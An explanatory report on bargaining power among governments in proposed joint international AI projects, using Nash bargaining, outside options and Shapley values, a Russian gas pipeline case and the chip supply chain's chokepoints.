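# Bargaining power in joint international AI projects

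## Joint AI projects and what partners bring to them

In a joint AI project, several governments fund, supply and oversee the development of advanced AI. No such project exists as of December 2026. Researchers have proposed several designs, mostly based on an older venture: CERN, the European particle physics laboratory; Airbus, the aircraft maker that European governments built up together; or Intelsat, the intergovernmental organisation that ran the first worldwide satellite network.

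The United States leads the world in AI, but its companies depend on Dutch chipmaking machines, Korean memory chips, and engineers from allied countries. If the United States decided to build advanced AI jointly with these allies, they might ask in return for votes, data centres on their own soil, or a veto over the release of a dangerous model. Whether they got any of these would depend on their bargaining power, meaning their ability to get terms close to those they want. That power depends on what they bring to the project and on how well each side could manage without the other.

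### What counts as a joint project

The philosopher William MacAskill offers a usable definition in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can.) He defines an international project as one "sponsored by and meaningfully overseen by the governments of multiple countries". This requires both sponsorship and oversight, and several arrangements that people discuss alongside international projects have only one of them, or neither.

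Some proposed AI treaties would only set rules. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes an International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would monitor whether states enforce agreed safeguards on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Its members would inspect and restrict but build nothing together. The paper also describes a Secure Chips Agreement, under which only states with certified regulation could import the most advanced chips. This is a trade bargain in which importing states get hardware in exchange for regulating AI, but gain no say over the models that other states train.

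A private AI company with foreign shareholders is closer to a joint project, since the investors pay for development. But a foreign government that buys shares gets what any shareholder gets, and the company still answers to its home state's laws and security agencies. Forethought's plan is a borderline case, because the project would sell equity to companies as well as countries. It still counts as a joint project because only countries would vote.

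Real agreements could mix these types. Under Forethought's proposal, members would ban frontier training outside the project, and outside countries that stop training frontier models would get cheap access and a share of equity. Such a deal would combine a rules treaty and a trade agreement with the project itself, and a state with little to offer the project could still bargain with its promise not to compete.

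### Four proposals

Belfield's paper, dated September 2024 and circulated more widely from July 2025, mainly describes a partnership between the United States, its allies and AI companies. The partners would start with a pilot, invest more if it went well, and later bring the remaining frontier projects into the partnership. Access to scarce advanced chips would be a key reason to join.

Under MacAskill's January 2026 plan, "Intelsat for AGI", the founding members would be the Five Eyes (the intelligence-sharing group of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and four countries that matter to the chip supply chain: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The project would hire one or more existing companies to develop the models, and the United States would hold a narrow majority of the votes.

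The other two proposals leave the United States out. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, a memo hosted by Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, that "AI bridge powers" could reach the frontier by pooling what they have, and that otherwise each must either depend on American or Chinese systems or fall behind. These countries, more commonly called middle powers, are mid-sized economies that have real assets in AI but cannot match the United States or China alone.

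The fourth, *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026), sketches a project of the European Union, Canada and Australia, with an open invitation to the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea. The policy analyst Anton Leicht wrote it in June 2026, just after the United States government had used export controls to shut down Fable 5, then the leading model, cutting off its allies as a side effect. Leicht expects that governments will not pursue such a project, and invites sceptics to read the essay as a demonstration of how much it would take.

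Governments have taken up none of the four. The nearest thing to a test came on 13 November 2026, when the leaders of the European Union met in Dublin for their first in-depth discussion of AI. According to *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning* in The Brussels Times, they heard from the head of the French AI company Mistral and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, and agreed to return to the subject on 5 February 2027. The European Commission, the Union's executive, is planning seven "AI gigafactories" (large shared computing sites) backed by about €30 billion, and has promised a proposal on financing "tech sovereignty" more widely. The sites could be used for a joint frontier model, but building them commits nobody to one, and Stanciuc (2026), in *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc’s first AI summit*, reported that the plan had stalled. The columnist Soumaya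 Keynes, in *Where is Europe’s AI boom?*, mentions the idea of a European frontier model costing roughly €800 billion over three years, but treats it as a daydream.

### What it takes to train a frontier model

To train a model, a developer runs an enormous quantity of text and other data through specialised chips for months, while software adjusts the billions of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model behaves. The processing capacity this uses is called compute. Developers also need compute for the many experiments before the main training run, further training after it, and running the finished model.

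Leicht gives the most complete list of what a project would need if it started almost from nothing and ran for four years. Leicht warns that the numbers could be far off and is confident only in their order of magnitude.

| Input | Rough quantity | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and the data centres to house them | 3 million chips of Nvidia's Blackwell class, drawing 5–6 gigawatts | $275–300 billion |
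| Rented compute until those are ready | Whatever the market and public supercomputers can supply | $25 billion |
| Staff | About 7 founders, 150 senior researchers and 3,000 technical staff | $65 billion |
| Existing AI companies, for their teams, data and intellectual property | About half of the sector in the member countries | $25 billion |
| Electricity and grid improvements | Supply for the data centres | $13 billion |
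| Access to foreign AI coding agents | First 18 months | $3 billion |

Leicht adds about $80 billion to keep the support of voters and host regions, for instance through cheaper electricity, bringing the total to roughly $500 billion. More than half of that is spent on chips and the buildings that house them.

Abecassis and colleagues give much smaller figures, projecting that in 2028 the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion and the leading cluster of chips $20.6 billion. These estimates conflict less with Leicht's than they seem to, because they cover a single training run and a single cluster, whereas Leicht prices a whole developer that must keep experimenting for years while running its own AI agents. Abecassis and colleagues also say that staying at the frontier costs far more than building one model. Leicht's larger figure is the better guide for a partner deciding what to contribute.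 Belfield also expected cumulative investment to reach hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, and Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, observed in 2026 that the world's capital spending on AI was already approaching $1 trillion a year.

These inputs are unevenly held, and different countries lead in different ones. Chips are the clearest case. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the American company Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the world's AI compute, and one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Tech race* notes that the Dutch firm ASML dominates extreme ultraviolet lithography, which the most advanced chip factories need. More money does not quickly end this dependence. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, found that chip production had become a binding constraint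 on the growth of compute because new manufacturing capacity takes years to build.

AI talent is more widely spread, at least by origin. Abecassis and colleagues count 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as either coming from or working in a country other than the United States and China. A good deal of that count depends on including people by origin, such as someone who left Canada or France long ago and has worked in California ever since. The figure shows how many people the middle powers could try to call home, but it is little evidence of who would come. Leicht also wants engineers who have recently worked at a frontier laboratory and know its unpublished methods, which is a narrower criterion than citations.

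Most training data is public, so no country has much of an advantage in it. Data that experts write, label or check is expensive, and private companies usually own it. Abecassis and colleagues suggest that partners could share the cost of producing this data and add data from their own industries.

The United States hosts 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, by Stanford HAI's count. But several middle powers have room to build, and Leicht names Australia, Canada and Norway as attractive hosts, and France and Finland for their nuclear power. Leicht thinks that private capital markets in the middle powers are too shallow for a project of this size, and that governments would therefore have to provide most of the money.

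The newest thing a joint project needs is access to a leading AI model. AI agents now write and run much of the code inside a frontier laboratory, so a newcomer needs somebody else's best model to build its own. American companies own most of the models worth renting. The European Council on Foreign Relations counts only one European model, Mistral's Large 4, among the world's 64 best language models, and the other 63 are American or Chinese. A project without the United States would therefore begin by buying access to models from the companies it hopes to catch up with.

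### Who holds the compute

The most familiar figures for compute date from 2025. Abecassis and colleagues estimated that the United States had about 75% of the world's AI compute, China 15% and the European Union 5%. The American and Chinese numbers come from Epoch AI, which measured clusters of AI chips as of May 2025.

The clusters charted in the memo total about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, a unit that measures chips by the performance of one Nvidia H100. This is less than a tenth of Stanford HAI's world total of 17.1 million. Of the charted H100-equivalents, 1,079,000 were in the United States, 231,000 in China and 79,000 in the other G7 countries.

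Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, published in October 2026, gives a broader count, using customs records and domestic production to estimate where AI chips have ended up since 2022. About 72% of the compute went to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips that China makes itself. Epoch's yearly figures, which Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week* reproduces, show the American share of new compute at 60–63% in each year from 2022 to 2024, 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026.

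| What the figure measures | United States | China | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance of known chip clusters, 2025 | about 75% | 15% | 5% (EU) |
| All AI compute supplied from 2022 to mid-2026 | 72% | about 10% | not given |
| New AI compute, first half of 2026 | 78% | not given | not given |
| Current capacity by electricity use, 2026 | not given | about 11% | about 5% |
| Current capacity by chip performance, 2026 | not given | about 5% | not given |

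The 75% and 72% figures measure different things, so the drop between them does not show American decline. Within the newer data, where the years are comparable, the American share is rising. China's position is less certain. The last two rows come from Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which explains that Chinese chips need more electricity for the same work, so a count in gigawatts overstates China's computing power. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total.

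Europe's share has slipped to about 5%, from the 6–7% that analysts reported for early 2025. This weakens the Oxford-hosted memo's claim that existing and planned European compute, together with that of other middle powers, would probably be enough to produce frontier models within the next few years. The German supercomputer Jupiter, which the memo lists among the available assets, has 24,000 chips, less than 1% of the number on Leicht's list. Seven gigafactories with 100,000 chips each, the size the memo expected, would supply under a quarter of that number. Other possible partners are growing faster. Europe 2031 counts almost 24 gigawatts at announced sites of a gigawatt or more in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil, compared with the 21 gigawatts it projects for all of Europe by 2031. Some of these sites may never be finished.

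A country's share of the world's AI compute also overstates what its government could contribute. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a machine's location does not determine who uses it, since many systems are open to customers elsewhere through the cloud. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that a fifth of Chinese compute in November 2026 came through remote access, much of it from data centres in Southeast Asia. Ownership matters even more. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Their data centres in Europe count towards Europe's share, although the chips belong to American firms. Even the US government would have to buy, rent or requisition most of the compute it promised to its partners.

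## What makes a partner strong in a negotiation

A large share of some input, such as the United States' share of compute, is not enough by itself to secure good terms. Discussions of bargaining power often fail to distinguish between the size of a partner's contribution, how easily someone else could replace it, what the partner would have without a deal (its fallback), and how many votes it holds once the project exists.

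A contribution can be a small part of a project's budget and still be hard to replace. In Leicht's budget, renting foreign AI coding agents costs less than a quarter as much as electricity, but many governments could supply the electricity and very few companies could supply the agents. In *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* (2026), a June interview, Leicht expects that engineers without these agents would work much more slowly and fall further behind as rival laboratories kept using their own. The agents are therefore an essential input, meaning that the project would fail or fall badly behind without them and nobody else could soon replace them. Their price is low because companies sell them widely, so it would no longer indicate their worth if a government banned the sale.

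Small countries can hold such inputs too. The Bennett School of Public Policy at the University of Cambridge (2026) observes that a country's leverage in the AI supply chain can far exceed its ordinary diplomatic influence, and gives ASML's lithography machines as an example.

A partner that supplies an irreplaceable input still has little bargaining power if it has no good alternative to a deal. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) points out that the United States depends on chip suppliers in Europe, Japan and South Korea, which in turn rely on American processors, models and cloud services. If talks failed, both sides would probably go on trading roughly as they do now. A middle power could also fall back on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Brookings recommends keeping these in reserve and notes that Chinese models close to the frontier cost very little to obtain.

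Votes are among the things the partners bargain over. Under MacAskill's plan, the United States would hold a narrow majority of the votes because it would already be the strongest partner before anyone cast one. Once the project is running, votes also give members power, though a member's power to decide outcomes can differ greatly from its share of the votes.

### Splitting the surplus between two partners

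Suppose a leading state and the supplier of an important chipmaking input could run a joint project worth 100 units. Without a deal, the leader could run a slower, worse project alone, worth 70 to it, and the supplier would have 10. The joint project is worth 20 more than the two fallbacks combined. This 20 is the surplus, and the two can bargain only over it, since neither will accept less than its fallback.

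*The Bargaining Problem* (John Nash, 1950) works out how two rational bargainers of equal skill should divide the gains from a deal. It starts from conditions that a sensible answer ought to meet. No other available deal should be better for both sides, and two sides in identical positions should do equally well. Removing deals that the two would not have chosen should not change the outcome, and neither should the units used to measure each side's satisfaction. Only one rule meets all these conditions, and it picks the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over what they would get without a deal.

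If the leader gets x, the supplier gets 100 − x, and the product of their gains over their fallbacks of 70 and 10 is (x − 70) × (90 − x). The product is 15 × 5 = 75 at x = 85 and reaches its maximum, 10 × 10 = 100, at x = 80. The leader therefore gets 80 and the supplier 20, which is each side's fallback plus half the surplus of 20.

Now suppose the leader learns to make the input itself, at some cost, and its fallback rises to 85. The surplus shrinks to 5, and the split becomes 87.5 for the leader and 12.5 for the supplier. The supplier's product is as good as before and the project is still worth 100, but the supplier has lost more than a third of its share because the leader's alternative improved. Leicht fears the same could happen to the middle powers, arguing that unless they modernise their factories to work closely with frontier models, the United States can rebuild the capacity at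 home and remove the bottleneck.

The supplier can also gain by improving its own fallback. If that fallback rises from 10 to 25 while the leader's stays at 70, the leader gets 72.5 and the supplier gets 27.5, up from 20. The supplier would therefore pay up to 7.5 for an alternative it never intends to use.

Splitting the surplus in half presupposes that the partners can pay each other. In Nash's example, Bill and Jack own a few household objects and value them differently. If they can only swap, the best bargain gives Bill a gain of 12 and Jack a gain of 5. If they can also pay each other, and one unit of satisfaction is worth one unit of money to both, they can trade more efficiently and gain 9 each. Much of what states would exchange in an AI project, such as vetoes, security guarantees or the right to host a data centre, has no agreed price, so their deals may well look more like the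 swap, with uneven gains.

The leader's fallback of 70 is the hardest number to estimate. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a 2025 paper on treaties enforced partly by hardware in AI chips, treats a state's fallback as a gamble on winning a race. If a leader has an 80% chance of winning a prize worth 100, and a one-in-eight chance that the race ends in a catastrophe that leaves it with nothing, its fallback is 100 × 0.8 × 0.875 = 70. If it raises its estimate of the risk of catastrophe to one in four, its fallback drops to 60, and the split with the supplier moves to 75 and 25. The leader's estimate of how dangerous AI is would therefore affect the terms as much as any chip factory. The paper finds that a state with an 80% chance of winning could still gain by joining an equal treaty, given plausible values for the prize and the danger. If the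 leader stays reluctant, the state that is behind could offer it concessions.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) is more doubtful about concessions. It argues that racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, makes strategic sense only if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, which is also the case in which war and loss of control are most likely. If so, states overrate the option of going it alone. But the paper also holds that no realistic commitment between states can change the relative payoffs when a state's survival is at stake, in which case concessions would achieve little. Both papers are about rivals. Money, sites and votes are more likely to bring in a reluctant leader among allies, who do not threaten each other's survival.

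### When a better fallback changes nothing

Under Nash's formula, a partner gets a better deal whenever its fallback improves, even if it would never use that fallback. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton argue in *An outside option experiment* (1989) that economists had applied the formula naively, by treating whatever a bargainer could get elsewhere as its fallback. Their alternative, the outside option principle, holds that an outside option affects a deal only if the bargainer would otherwise take it.

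Suppose two sides take turns making offers, and each refusal delays the deal by one round, shrinking its value to 99% of what it was. The side making an offer has to give the other side only as much as that side could get by refusing and making its own offer a round later. If the proposer's share is x, the other side gets 0.99x. The two shares add up to the whole, so x is about 50.3%. With shorter rounds, each delay loses less value, and the split approaches 50–50.

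Suppose either side can now leave for good after refusing an offer. A supplier that could earn 10 elsewhere would not leave if offered 50, so its threat to leave is not credible. A leader that could earn 70 elsewhere would leave, so the supplier must offer it 70 and has no reason to offer more. The leader gets 70 and the supplier gets 30, whereas Nash's formula gave them 80 and 20. Raising the supplier's fallback to 25 would not change the deal, because 25 is still less than the 30 it already gets.

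| Fallbacks (leader, supplier) | Nash's solution | Outside option principle, equally patient sides |
|---|---|---|
| 70, 10 | 80, 20 | 70, 30 |
| 85, 10 | 87.5, 12.5 | 85, 15 |
| 70, 25 | 72.5, 27.5 | 70, 30 |

The supplier does better under the outside option principle in every row, because the leader gets only what it could have had alone and the supplier gets the whole surplus. But the supplier cannot increase its share by improving its own fallback. A fallback worth less than 30 has no effect on the split, and one worth more than 30 would leave no surplus to share.

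In a laboratory experiment by Binmore and his co-authors, the outside option principle predicted outcomes well compared with the conventional use of Nash's formula. In *Honesty and Informal Agreements*, Dufwenberg, Servátka and Vadovič (2015) later tested the conventional approach ("split-the-difference") and the outside option principle ("deal-me-out") on informal agreements, which people keep out of honesty, though this is harder when they are tempted to break them. A version of deal-me-out clearly did better. This gives some support for applying the principle to states, whose agreements often cannot be enforced in court, but laboratory volunteers do not have ministries, voters or armies.

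The bargaining model that suits states depends on what pushes them to settle. In *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) compared two pressures, impatience and the risk that talks break down, and found that each leads to Nash's solution with the right disagreement point. If an event outside the sides' control, such as an election, might end the talks, the disagreement point should be what each side would be left with afterwards. If delay is the only pressure, it should be what each side receives while the talks continue.

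A leading state would get almost as much during a stalemate as it would if talks failed. American companies would go on training models while the diplomats talked, so the leader would keep most of its 70, and that fallback belongs in Nash's formula. The supplier's 10 belongs there too, if it comes from selling the same products as before. But suppose the supplier could get 25 by joining a rival project of middle powers. That 25 is an outside option in the strict sense, because the supplier cannot have it while still negotiating with the leader. Nash's formula therefore still uses fallbacks of 70 and 10, which gives the supplier 20. Since 25 is more than 20, the leader has to match it, leaving 75 for the leader and 25 for the supplier.

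This mixed case probably comes closest to the position of the Netherlands or South Korea. It suggests that a rival project gives them leverage only if they would really join it, and that this leverage then gets them a deal worth about as much as the rival project.

Patience also strengthens a partner's position. When the sides can answer each other's offers quickly, they split the surplus in inverse proportion to their discount rates. A supplier that discounts the future at 10% a year, facing a leader that discounts it at 20%, would get two thirds of the surplus. Leicht estimates that every six months of delay adds about $100 billion to the cost of a middle-power frontier project, so governments that count on it as their alternative weaken their bargaining position by waiting. A leading state that fears being overtaken by China may be just as impatient.

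### Several partners at once

Giving each partner half the surplus has no obvious equivalent when there are more than two partners, because some of them could form a smaller project without the others. Cooperative game theory, which studies what groups of players can achieve together, offers several ways to divide the proceeds. The most useful here is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) describes it as a player's expected marginal worth to a group that forms at random. It equals the average amount by which the total rises when that player joins, taken over every possible order in which the players could join one at a time.

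A project might have four possible members: a leader, the only supplier of an essential chip, and two countries, A and B, that could each host the data centres equally well. The project produces 100 if it has the leader, the supplier and at least one host, and nothing otherwise. The four can join in 24 different orders, and in each order the member who completes the required group adds the whole 100.

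The leader completes the set in 10 orders. It arrives last in 6 of them, and in the other 4 it arrives third, after the supplier and one of the two hosts, in either order. The supplier also completes the set in 10 orders, by the same count. Each host completes it in only 2 orders, when it arrives third, after the leader and the supplier.

| Player | Orders in which it completes the set | Share |
|---|---|---|
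| Leader | 10 of 24 | 41.7 |
| Chip supplier | 10 of 24 | 41.7 |
| Host A | 2 of 24 | 8.3 |
| Host B | 2 of 24 | 8.3 |

The supplier gets as much as the leader, even if its chips cost little, because the project would be worthless if either of them left. The hosts get little, even if they pay for enormous buildings, because each could replace the other.

If the two hosts merge, or agree to negotiate only as a pair, the project has three members and needs all of them. Each comes last in a third of the orders, so each gets 33.3. The hosts double their joint share from 16.7 to 33.3 without contributing anything new. Merging can also reduce a pair's joint share. If the leader and the supplier merged, their joint share would fall from 83.3 to 66.7, because the hosts would then face one veto instead of two. Segal's general condition, from *Collusion, Exclusion, and Inclusion in Random-Order Bargaining*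 (2003), is that merging is profitable when other players' presence makes the merging players less complementary to each other, and unprofitable when it makes them more so. The hosts become substitutes only once the leader and the supplier are there, so they gain by merging.

Suppliers also lose bargaining power when they can be replaced. If a second supplier appears with an equally good chip, the leader's share rises from 41.7 to 53.3 and the four others get 11.7 each, so the original supplier loses nearly three quarters of its share. If the leader learns to make the chip itself, it gets 66.7, the hosts get 16.7 each, and the suppliers get nothing.

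There are two main reasons to take these numbers seriously. The first is that the Shapley value is the only rule that meets four conditions. *Cooperative Games* (Serrano, 2007) explains that it shares out the whole total, treats equal contributors equally, gives nothing to a player who adds nothing, and, when two games are added together, gives each player the sum of its shares in the two. The second is a property that the economist Roger Myerson described in 1980. For any two players, each would lose the same amount if the other withdrew, so neither can threaten the other with a larger loss. If host B left, the leader's share would drop from 41.7 to 33.3, a loss of 8.3. If the leader left, host B would lose its whole share of 8.3.

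The main alternative to the Shapley value is the core, the set of divisions that no group of players could improve on by leaving and working on its own. In the four-player project, the leader, the supplier and host A can produce 100 without host B. If host B received anything, those three would share less than 100, and they could all gain by leaving it out. The same holds for host A, so in the core both hosts get nothing. After a merger, the hosts could get anything from nothing to 100, since the other players can't produce anything without them.

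The core has serious weaknesses as a prediction. *Coalitional Game Theory for Communication Networks* (2009) notes that it can be empty or very large, and that the divisions in it can be unfair to some players. In the example it is large, because it includes every division of the 100 between the leader and the supplier, even those that leave one of them with nothing. It would be empty if three middle powers were negotiating and any two of them could build the whole project, because whatever division they settled on, two of them could do better by dropping the third. Serrano describes this game with votes in place of states, and interprets an empty core as a sign that any agreement would be fragile.

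The disagreement over the hosts is harder to settle. *Bargaining for Revenue Shares on Tree Trading Networks* (2013) gives the example of a seller with one good and two buyers who value it at 12 and 6. The Shapley value gives the seller 7, the higher buyer 4 and the lower buyer 1, although the lower buyer never gets the good. The paper calls this clearly undesirable. Shapley had already found the same pattern in a market for gloves, where a pair sells for a dollar and a single glove is worthless. If one person has a left glove and two people each have a right glove, the right-glove owners get about 17 cents each, though under competition the price of a right glove would be zero. Shapley defended this result by arguing that the owners of the plentiful gloves could collude, for example by keeping some off the market, and that the value gives them credit for this possibility.

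By that argument, the answer depends on whether the hosts can act together. Canada, Australia and Norway bidding against each other for a data centre would end up close to the core, receiving nothing beyond their costs. Members of the European Union, which already negotiate jointly on trade, would have a better claim to the Shapley share. More competing hosts weaken either claim. With five interchangeable hosts, their combined Shapley share is less than 5.

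### Evidence from gas pipelines

Nobody has negotiated a joint AI project whose terms could test these formulas, but economists have compared the theory with the results of bargaining between states over natural gas. Hubert and Ikonnikova (2009), in *Investment Options and Bargaining Power*, studied Russia and six countries that its pipelines to Western Europe crossed or might cross. They estimated how much profit each group of countries could earn without the rest, and used the Shapley value to divide the total.

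If nobody could build new pipelines, Russia would get 57% of the profit, Ukraine 32% and Belarus 11%. When Hubert and Ikonnikova allowed each group of countries to build the pipelines open to it, Russia's share rose to 82%, while Ukraine's fell to 10% and Belarus's to 4%. The possibility of building these pipelines changed the shares even though all the countries acting together would have had no reason to build any of them. The leader's ability to make a chip would change the shares in the same way.

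Most of the change came from Nord Stream, a pipeline under the Baltic Sea that needed no transit country. It was the most expensive option, but by itself it raised Russia's share from 57% to 80%. The overland routes mattered far less. Removing any one of them while keeping all the other options changed Russia's share by half a percentage point or less. This resembles the chip example, in which the leader gains more from making the chip itself than from finding a second foreign supplier. A leading state that wants better terms from its allies may therefore care more about domestic capacity than about playing them off against each other.

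Hubert and Ikonnikova also allowed for construction time by weighting each option by 1/(1 + r)^t, where t is the delay in years and r is the rate at which countries discount the future. With a four-year delay and a discount rate of 10%, the new pipelines count for 68% and the existing ones for 32%. Russia's share is then about 75%, Ukraine's 17% and Belarus's 6.5%. Hubert and Ikonnikova compared these shares with the transit fees and gas prices agreed around 2001 and 2002, and found that they fitted Ukraine and Belarus surprisingly well. The nucleolus, a rule that in this case picks a single division from the middle of the core, gave both countries too little.

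Later work also supports the Shapley value. *Pipeline Power* found that Nord Stream's strategic value easily justified its cost to Russia and Germany, and that the Shapley value's ranking of three controversial pipeline projects was consistent with the investment that took place. *Modelling transfer profits as externalities in a cooperative game-theoretic model* (2019) reviews the evidence and concludes that the Shapley value explains gas markets better than the nucleolus. But the economist Franz Hubert is an author of both studies that this review relies on, so the support is narrower than it looks. Hubert and Ikonnikova also call their comparison somewhat speculative, since it requires guessing what the countries would have paid for gas if there had been no exports to Western Europe.

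The gas case also shows that states sometimes fail to make a deal that would benefit them all, contrary to what the theory assumes. In January 2009 Russia and Ukraine could not agree on prices and transit fees, and the main gas route to Europe was shut for two weeks, which hurt everyone along it.

### Where the formulas stop helping

The value of advanced AI is harder to estimate than profits from gas. Nash assumed that each side fully knows the other's preferences, but in an AI project both sides may be unsure even of their own fallbacks. Suppose the leader's fallback is 70 but its officials believe it is 92. They will refuse any offer below 92, the supplier will refuse anything below 10, and the talks will fail, although a deal worth 100 was available, 20 more than the two fallbacks combined. The leader also has a reason to exaggerate, because under Nash's formula it gains half a point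 for each point it adds to the other side's estimate of its fallback.

States also care about how much their partners gain. Leicht argues that Europeans could become richer in absolute terms through American AI and still lose the ability to resist American demands over land, resources or military bases. In the earlier example with a surplus of 20, any division leaves both sides better off if each considers only its own gain. If each subtracts half of the other's gain from its own, the leader must get between 6.7 and 13.3, or one side will prefer no deal. If each subtracts all of the other's gain, only an equal split is acceptable, and it leaves both sides indifferent between signing and walking away. Concern about relative gains can therefore prevent a deal that would make both sides richer. This concern should be weaker between close allies, and stronger the more a partner fears that its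 ally will later bully it.

The supplier's strength also depends on when AI produces its value. The weighting in the gas study works because a pipeline earns a fairly steady profit every year. If the leader needs four years to make the chip supplier's input itself, the same weighting gives the supplier about 15, between the 20 it gets while the leader depends on it and the 12.5 it gets afterwards. AI may not pay out so evenly. If most of the value comes in the next four years, the supplier's share stays close to 20, because the leader's own factory arrives too late to matter. If most of it comes later, the share is close to 12.5. Leicht expects a lead in AI to compound, as better models help to build the next ones, which would make the early years count for more than their direct profits suggest. Two governments that agree about the factories and chips may therefore still disagree about the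 supplier's strength, because they expect advanced AI at different dates.

Nash also assumed that neither side can affect the other without its consent, but states can. A leading state that races ahead alone may leave its allies worse off than they are today, which lowers their fallback before talks begin. It can also bring threats about trade or defence into a negotiation about AI. Serrano notes that the basic cooperative model likewise ignores the effects that outsiders have on a group. All of these calculations depend on the partners keeping to the agreed division, even after one of them has made a contribution it cannot take back.

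## Chips and the machines that make them

In the worked examples, a supplier did well when the project needed its product and nobody else could make it. The closest real cases are in the chip industry. An AI accelerator, the kind of chip that trains and runs large models, depends on firms in at least five countries. A government that controls one of the steps might expect a good share of the surplus, but the Netherlands got much less than its place in the supply chain suggested when the United States pressed it, between 2022 and 2024, to stop selling some of its chipmaking machines to China.

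### From design to finished chip

Nvidia designs most accelerators, using American software to lay out the circuits. TSMC then makes the chips from silicon wafers, mostly in Taiwan. The factory coats a wafer with photoresist, a chemical that hardens or softens under light, and a lithography machine projects part of the circuit pattern onto it. Other machines wash away the softened resist, etch the uncovered silicon and strip off the remaining resist, and the cycle repeats for the next layer. In the last step, called advanced packaging, TSMC joins the processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply data fast enough to keep it from sitting idle. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of that memory.

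The lithography machine is the hardest of these to copy. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (billionths of a metre), and ASML makes all the machines that use it. *Challenges to Chokepoints*, Dylan's study based on interviews with former American and Dutch officials, describes how they work. A laser strikes droplets of tin 50,000 times a second and heats them to 220,000 degrees Celsius. Air and glass absorb the resulting light, so it has to cross a vacuum and bounce off mirrors built from hundreds of layers, which only the German firm Zeiss can make. Zeiss's role helps explain why Germany is among the founding members of MacAskill's project.

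A chokepoint is a step in the supply chain that one or a few suppliers control. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compares chokepoints using the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of all firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and American competition authorities consider a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

| Step | Index | Who holds the market |
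|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge lithography | 10,000 | ASML alone |
| Advanced packaging | 8,100 | TSMC, with close to 90% |
| High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 | Three firms |
| Cloud computing | 1,410 | Several large platforms |
| Use of frontier models | about 1,150 | About a dozen providers |

Fabrication would also rank near the top. According to Mint's *‘No more wafers’*, TSMC makes more than 90% of leading-edge chips and competes only with Samsung and Intel there, so fabrication's score would be above 8,100. For memory, a score of 4,174 among three firms means that the largest has between 45% and 57% of the market.

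A supplier can threaten an AI project by stopping deliveries, but raising prices does little. Akimitsu points out that an upstream input is only a small part of the finished product's cost, so a large increase in the price of photoresist would barely change the project's budget, while losing the supply would halt production.

Countries that no allied project would include control some of the worst chokepoints. Gallium, a metal used in chips, scores close to 9,800 because China produces almost all of it. Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC's A.I. Demand Surges* (2026) mentions a Reuters report that TSMC has begun looking for equipment with fewer rare-earth components in case China restricts exports.

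### How hard each supplier is to replace

The concentration index measures how few sellers there are today, but not how soon others could appear. Judged by how soon new sellers could appear, lithography is the clearest essential input. Developing EUV cost tens of billions of dollars. Canon has invested for years in stamping circuits onto wafers instead of projecting them, but the stamps wear out too quickly. Reuters reported in December 2025 that China had built a prototype EUV machine, but it was not commercially viable. The think tank ORF Middle East proposes that Japan, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and India develop a competing machine together. It sets out what each country would contribute, but describes the work as a decade-long programme, so the proposal does not threaten ASML on the timescale of most AI projects.

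Buyers of memory, packaging or fabrication have other suppliers. One of the three memory makers, Micron, is American, and Intel competes with TSMC in packaging. But buyers can switch only if a rival has spare capacity. At a ceremony in Arizona on 4 December 2026, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, joked to his customers that he had no more wafers to share, and AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, then asked him for more.

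A supplier that has sold out can decide which customers wait, which is a milder form of leverage than an embargo. That could matter a good deal to a joint project on the scale Leicht describes, which would need the same chips that the largest technology companies are queuing for. TSMC or ASML could contribute a place at the front of the queue without threatening anyone.

Governments own few of these suppliers. ASML, TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix are listed companies. So are Shin-Etsu Chemical and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, two of the three Japanese firms that dominate photoresist. The third, JSR, has belonged since 2024 to a fund backed by the Japanese government. The three compete for customers, so a chipmaker that had a dispute with one could try another. But the Japanese government could stop exports from all three at once by refusing licences, which makes it a stronger bargainer than any of the companies.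 A government can use licences to block a sale, but to make a company build more machines, or sell them cheaply to a joint project, it would usually have to pay. It may even have to pay to keep the company in the country. ORF Middle East describes a €2.51 billion Dutch investment plan, Project Beethoven, meant to stop ASML from expanding abroad instead of at home.

How soon a stoppage would hurt depends on what the supplier withholds.

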